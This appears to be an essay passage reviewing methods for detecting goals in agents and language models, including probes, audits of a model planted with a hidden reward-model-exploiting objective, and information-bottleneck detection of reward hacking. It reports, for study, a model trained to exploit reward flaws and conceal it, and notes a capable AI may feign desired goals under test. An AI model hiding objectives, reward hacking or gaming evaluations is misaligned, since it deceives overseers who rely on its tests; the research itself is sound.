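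A large difference in outcome when a system is removed isn't enough to show that it was optimizing, since removing a nail also changes where a plank ends up. The experimenter has to disturb the system in several ways and check that it recovers. This still doesn't show which result was the target. An animal that eats sweet fruit changes its blood sugar, its weight and the number of seeds on the ground, and removing the animal would change all three. To find out which one it steers, the experimenter needs disturbances that stop them from changing together, such as fruit without seeds or sweetness without calories.

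Directed information gives a weaker but more general check. Abel and colleagues suggest that a system is best thought of as an agent if and only if its plasticity (how much what it observes can influence what it does) and its empowerment (how much what it does can influence what it later observes) are both above zero. A thermometer that only displays a reading has plasticity but no empowerment over the weather. A wound-up music box can affect its surroundings, but it has no plasticity because nothing it could observe would affect what it plays.

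This conjecture is about a minimum requirement, and a weak one. The sweet-eater and an agent that avoids all sweet food both meet it, so meeting it doesn't show which of them is doing well or what either is pursuing. Empowerment also measures capacity, as it did in the 2005 definition by Alexander Klyubin and colleagues that *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) cites. An agent that can open every door in a building has the same empowerment whether it is looking for something or wandering.

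### Evidence from inside a network

Researchers can look for a target directly in a neural network by training a probe, a small program that learns to predict some variable from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity carries information about that variable.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested whether a model was drawn to useless keys, and also probed the model while it moved through its grid world. A nonlinear probe identified what was in each square with about 70 percent accuracy. On average, it placed the goal within two squares of its true position, even on the largest grids.

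Knowing roughly what the model represented helped explain its mistakes. The researchers worked out the best route on the map decoded by the probe and compared it with the model's moves. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Many of these moves look like sensible steps toward a goal by a model with a slightly wrong map, though probe errors could also produce some of the matches.

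A successful probe has the same weakness as a high mutual information score, because a network can carry information that it never uses. To check whether the network uses the information, researchers can edit its activity and see whether its behavior changes. In the maze-solving network, changing one number was often enough to send the agent somewhere else. In the language model, researchers replaced the internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Editing a single layer at the positions where the probes worked had no effect, so the model must have kept other copies of the information or used another route.

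Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained a second set of classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. The result fits their view that networks don't encode goals directly, but it is weak evidence, because very different sets of weights can compute the same thing, and goals are much harder to find in raw weights than in the activity of a network that is pursuing one. The networks also only sorted data points, so they had no outcomes to steer.

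### Audits of models with a planted objective

The natural way to test such methods is to plant an objective and see whether someone else can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model on invented documents describing flaws in the reward models used for training AI, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws and not to admit it.

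The model also exploited flaws that it had read about but never practiced exploiting. One would expect this from a model with a general aim of pleasing reward models, but not from one with only a collection of separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its weights and training data, and they found the objective using several methods, including searching the data and analyzing the model's internal features. The fourth could only chat with the model and did not find the objective.

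Searching the data worked partly because the researchers had put the objective there in writing. An objective that emerged by accident would probably leave fewer traces. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, gives this some support. It tested an automated investigator on 56 models with planted behaviors. Models trained on documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behavior. Tools that worked well by themselves often didn't help the investigator, which did best with tools that prompted the model in many ways.

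These audits measure how often investigators find a planted objective, but not how often they would report an objective in a model that has none. The second rate matters just as much to anyone who has to act on an investigator's report.

### Detecting reward hacking with an information bottleneck

Information theory offers another approach for language models trained against a reward model. Yuchun Miao and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model that must compress each answer into a short internal code before scoring it. Training rewards the code for information about which answers people preferred and penalizes other information about the text:

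maximize I(code; preference) − β × I(text; code | preference)

A larger β forces the reward model to discard more information. Ideally, it discards features such as length or flattering phrases wherever they don't help predict what people prefer, leaving less for the language model to exploit.

The codes can also help detect when a language model has begun to exploit the reward model. Ordinary answers form a cluster in the space of possible codes, and answers that exploited the reward model tended to fall far outside it. The 2024 method measured this with an index of how separate the two groups were. A 2025 follow-up by Miao and colleagues, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the center of the cluster adjusted for how widely the cluster spreads in each direction. Developers can track the share of outliers during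 training, or penalize the distance to keep the language model's answers close to the ordinary ones.

The method detects unusual answers, but an answer can be unusual because it is better than anything the original model wrote. The method can also miss reward hacking that looks ordinary. Compression removes features that were irrelevant in the training data, but a good proxy is relevant there by definition. For example, if people who compare answers tend to prefer longer ones, length predicts their preferences, so the bottleneck keeps it. A bottleneck trained to predict nourishment from taste would likewise keep information about sweetness.

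### Many goals fit the same behavior

The most general objection to all these tests is that any record of behavior fits many utility functions. A utility function that values every outcome equally makes every action optimal, and another could value only doing exactly what the agent did. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the observer may propose goals about the agent's own actions. For this reason, they advise against scoring a language model on goals about the text it writes.

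Both of these goals explain past behavior without predicting anything. The first gives no reason to expect one action over another, and the second doesn't cover new situations. It is harder to distinguish goals that do make predictions but make the same ones in every situation tried so far. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that runs to the cheese wants that piece or any piece, whether it wants to eat the cheese or only to have it, and whether it would accept mozzarella.

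There are many of those questions, but each can be tested with an experiment. If 16 goals are equally plausible and an agent always acts on its actual goal, four choices that each split the remaining goals in half will identify that goal. The experimenter doesn't have to answer every question. For example, someone who wants to keep a mouse out of a kitchen needs to know whether cheddar will attract it, but doesn't need to know whether it would prefer brie.

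These experiments can in principle identify a goal, as Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016. Their result requires an agent that always acts optimally and an experimenter who can put it in new environments. Real agents have wrong beliefs, so they don't always act optimally. An animal that avoids sweet food may dislike sweetness or think sweet food is poisonous, and a record of its meals is consistent with both explanations. Probing can help separate belief from desire, as the decoded maps did, but only if the probe recovers the information the agent actually uses.

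A capable AI system is harder to test because it may choose its behavior with the test in mind. If it is trying to pass, it will act as if it had whatever goal the testers hope to find. Its choice between two options then can't show whether it has that goal or is only trying to look good, unless it fails to recognize the test or misjudges what the testers want.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal need not be inside the agent. Their example is a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. This seems to be the familiar case of optimizing a proxy. One could test it by offering the mouse a yellow block and a piece of white cheese. If the mouse keeps choosing the yellow block after it has tasted both, it is steering toward yellow, whatever its trainer intended.

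### Where the agent ends

All of these tests require specifying which part of the world is the agent. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns that this boundary is often fuzzy, especially when one system is inside another. It also argues that judging agency from behavior alone is circular, because the behavior then defines the agency it was supposed to reveal.

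Directed information alone doesn't determine which of two interacting systems is the agent. In the framework of Abel and colleagues, swapping actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa, and an agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over it. For example, a person and a thermostat-controlled room influence each other, and directed information gives no reason to call the person the agent.

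Whether a system counts as optimizing can depend on where we draw its boundary. A thermostat isn't an agent under Kenton's definition, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently for a different heater. An artificial pancreas measures a person's blood glucose and delivers insulin. The person regulates their own glucose if the device counts as part of them, but their surroundings keep them alive if it doesn't.

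The choice of variables matters similarly. Kenton and colleagues note that if an observer leaves the real goal out of the model, the procedure labels that goal's immediate causes as goals instead. For example, an observer who omits nourishment would conclude that an agent seeking nourishment wants sweetness.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary, timescale and starting conditions that give the largest amount of semantic information, so that the physics would determine which systems count as agents. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but nobody has shown that it finds the boundaries people care about. A more practical reply is that the right boundary depends on what the observer plans to change. Someone about to deploy a frozen network needs to know what that network will do, while someone about to rerun training needs to know what the whole process steers toward. The two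 answers can differ without contradicting each other.

### Rocks that want to be rocks

If goals are only descriptions that fit behavior, a rock perfectly achieves the goal of being a rock. Rajcic and Søgaard make a similar point with a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so staying put is the best it can do, and it behaves as an ideal cheese-seeker would in a stone's body. Their other example is a mouse beside a black hole. The mouse ends up inside the black hole whichever way it runs, so all of its choices are equally good ways of getting there.

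*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) defines what it means to interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a hidden world that the machine is trying to influence. Under this definition, even a machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted as constantly acting on the hidden world, although those actions exist only in the interpretation.

Most of the tests above exclude the rock. It doesn't change when the pipe does, and scrambling its surroundings doesn't affect how long it lasts. On the utility-fit measure, the rock and the mouse by the black hole both score zero, since nothing they could do affects the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this probably deals with the rock, but they object that zero is also the highest score available in such a case, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse that wants to fall into the black hole from one that simply can't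 escape. They are right, but this seems harmless. A score of zero means that the situation provides no evidence, and an observer can get some by moving the mouse further away.

Their more serious objection concerns situations with several agents. Suppose two mice compete for a piece of cheese and one sees the other walk away from it. The mouse that left may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell, and the mouse watching has to guess which before it can choose well. Its best action depends on what it thinks the other thinks, and the calculations grow too quickly to carry out in full. The utility-fit score requires knowing what an ideal agent would do, so it may be impossible to compute in the settings where people would most like to use it.

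Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because any measure of it describes the fit between a system and the model someone has chosen for it. The premise is reasonable, but a fit can establish more than they allow. Once the observer has fixed the variables and the system's boundary, it is a matter of fact whether an agent still pursues the sweet food after learning that it doesn't nourish.

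Some researchers recommend putting AI agents in realistic simulations and watching what they do, without first deciding what the agents' goals are. That would catch some harmful behavior that a narrower test might miss. But someone still has to choose which situations to simulate, and a guess about what the agent is pursuing helps with that choice. The researchers also acknowledge that people keep finding new uses for these agents, so a simulation that is realistic now may not stay realistic for long.
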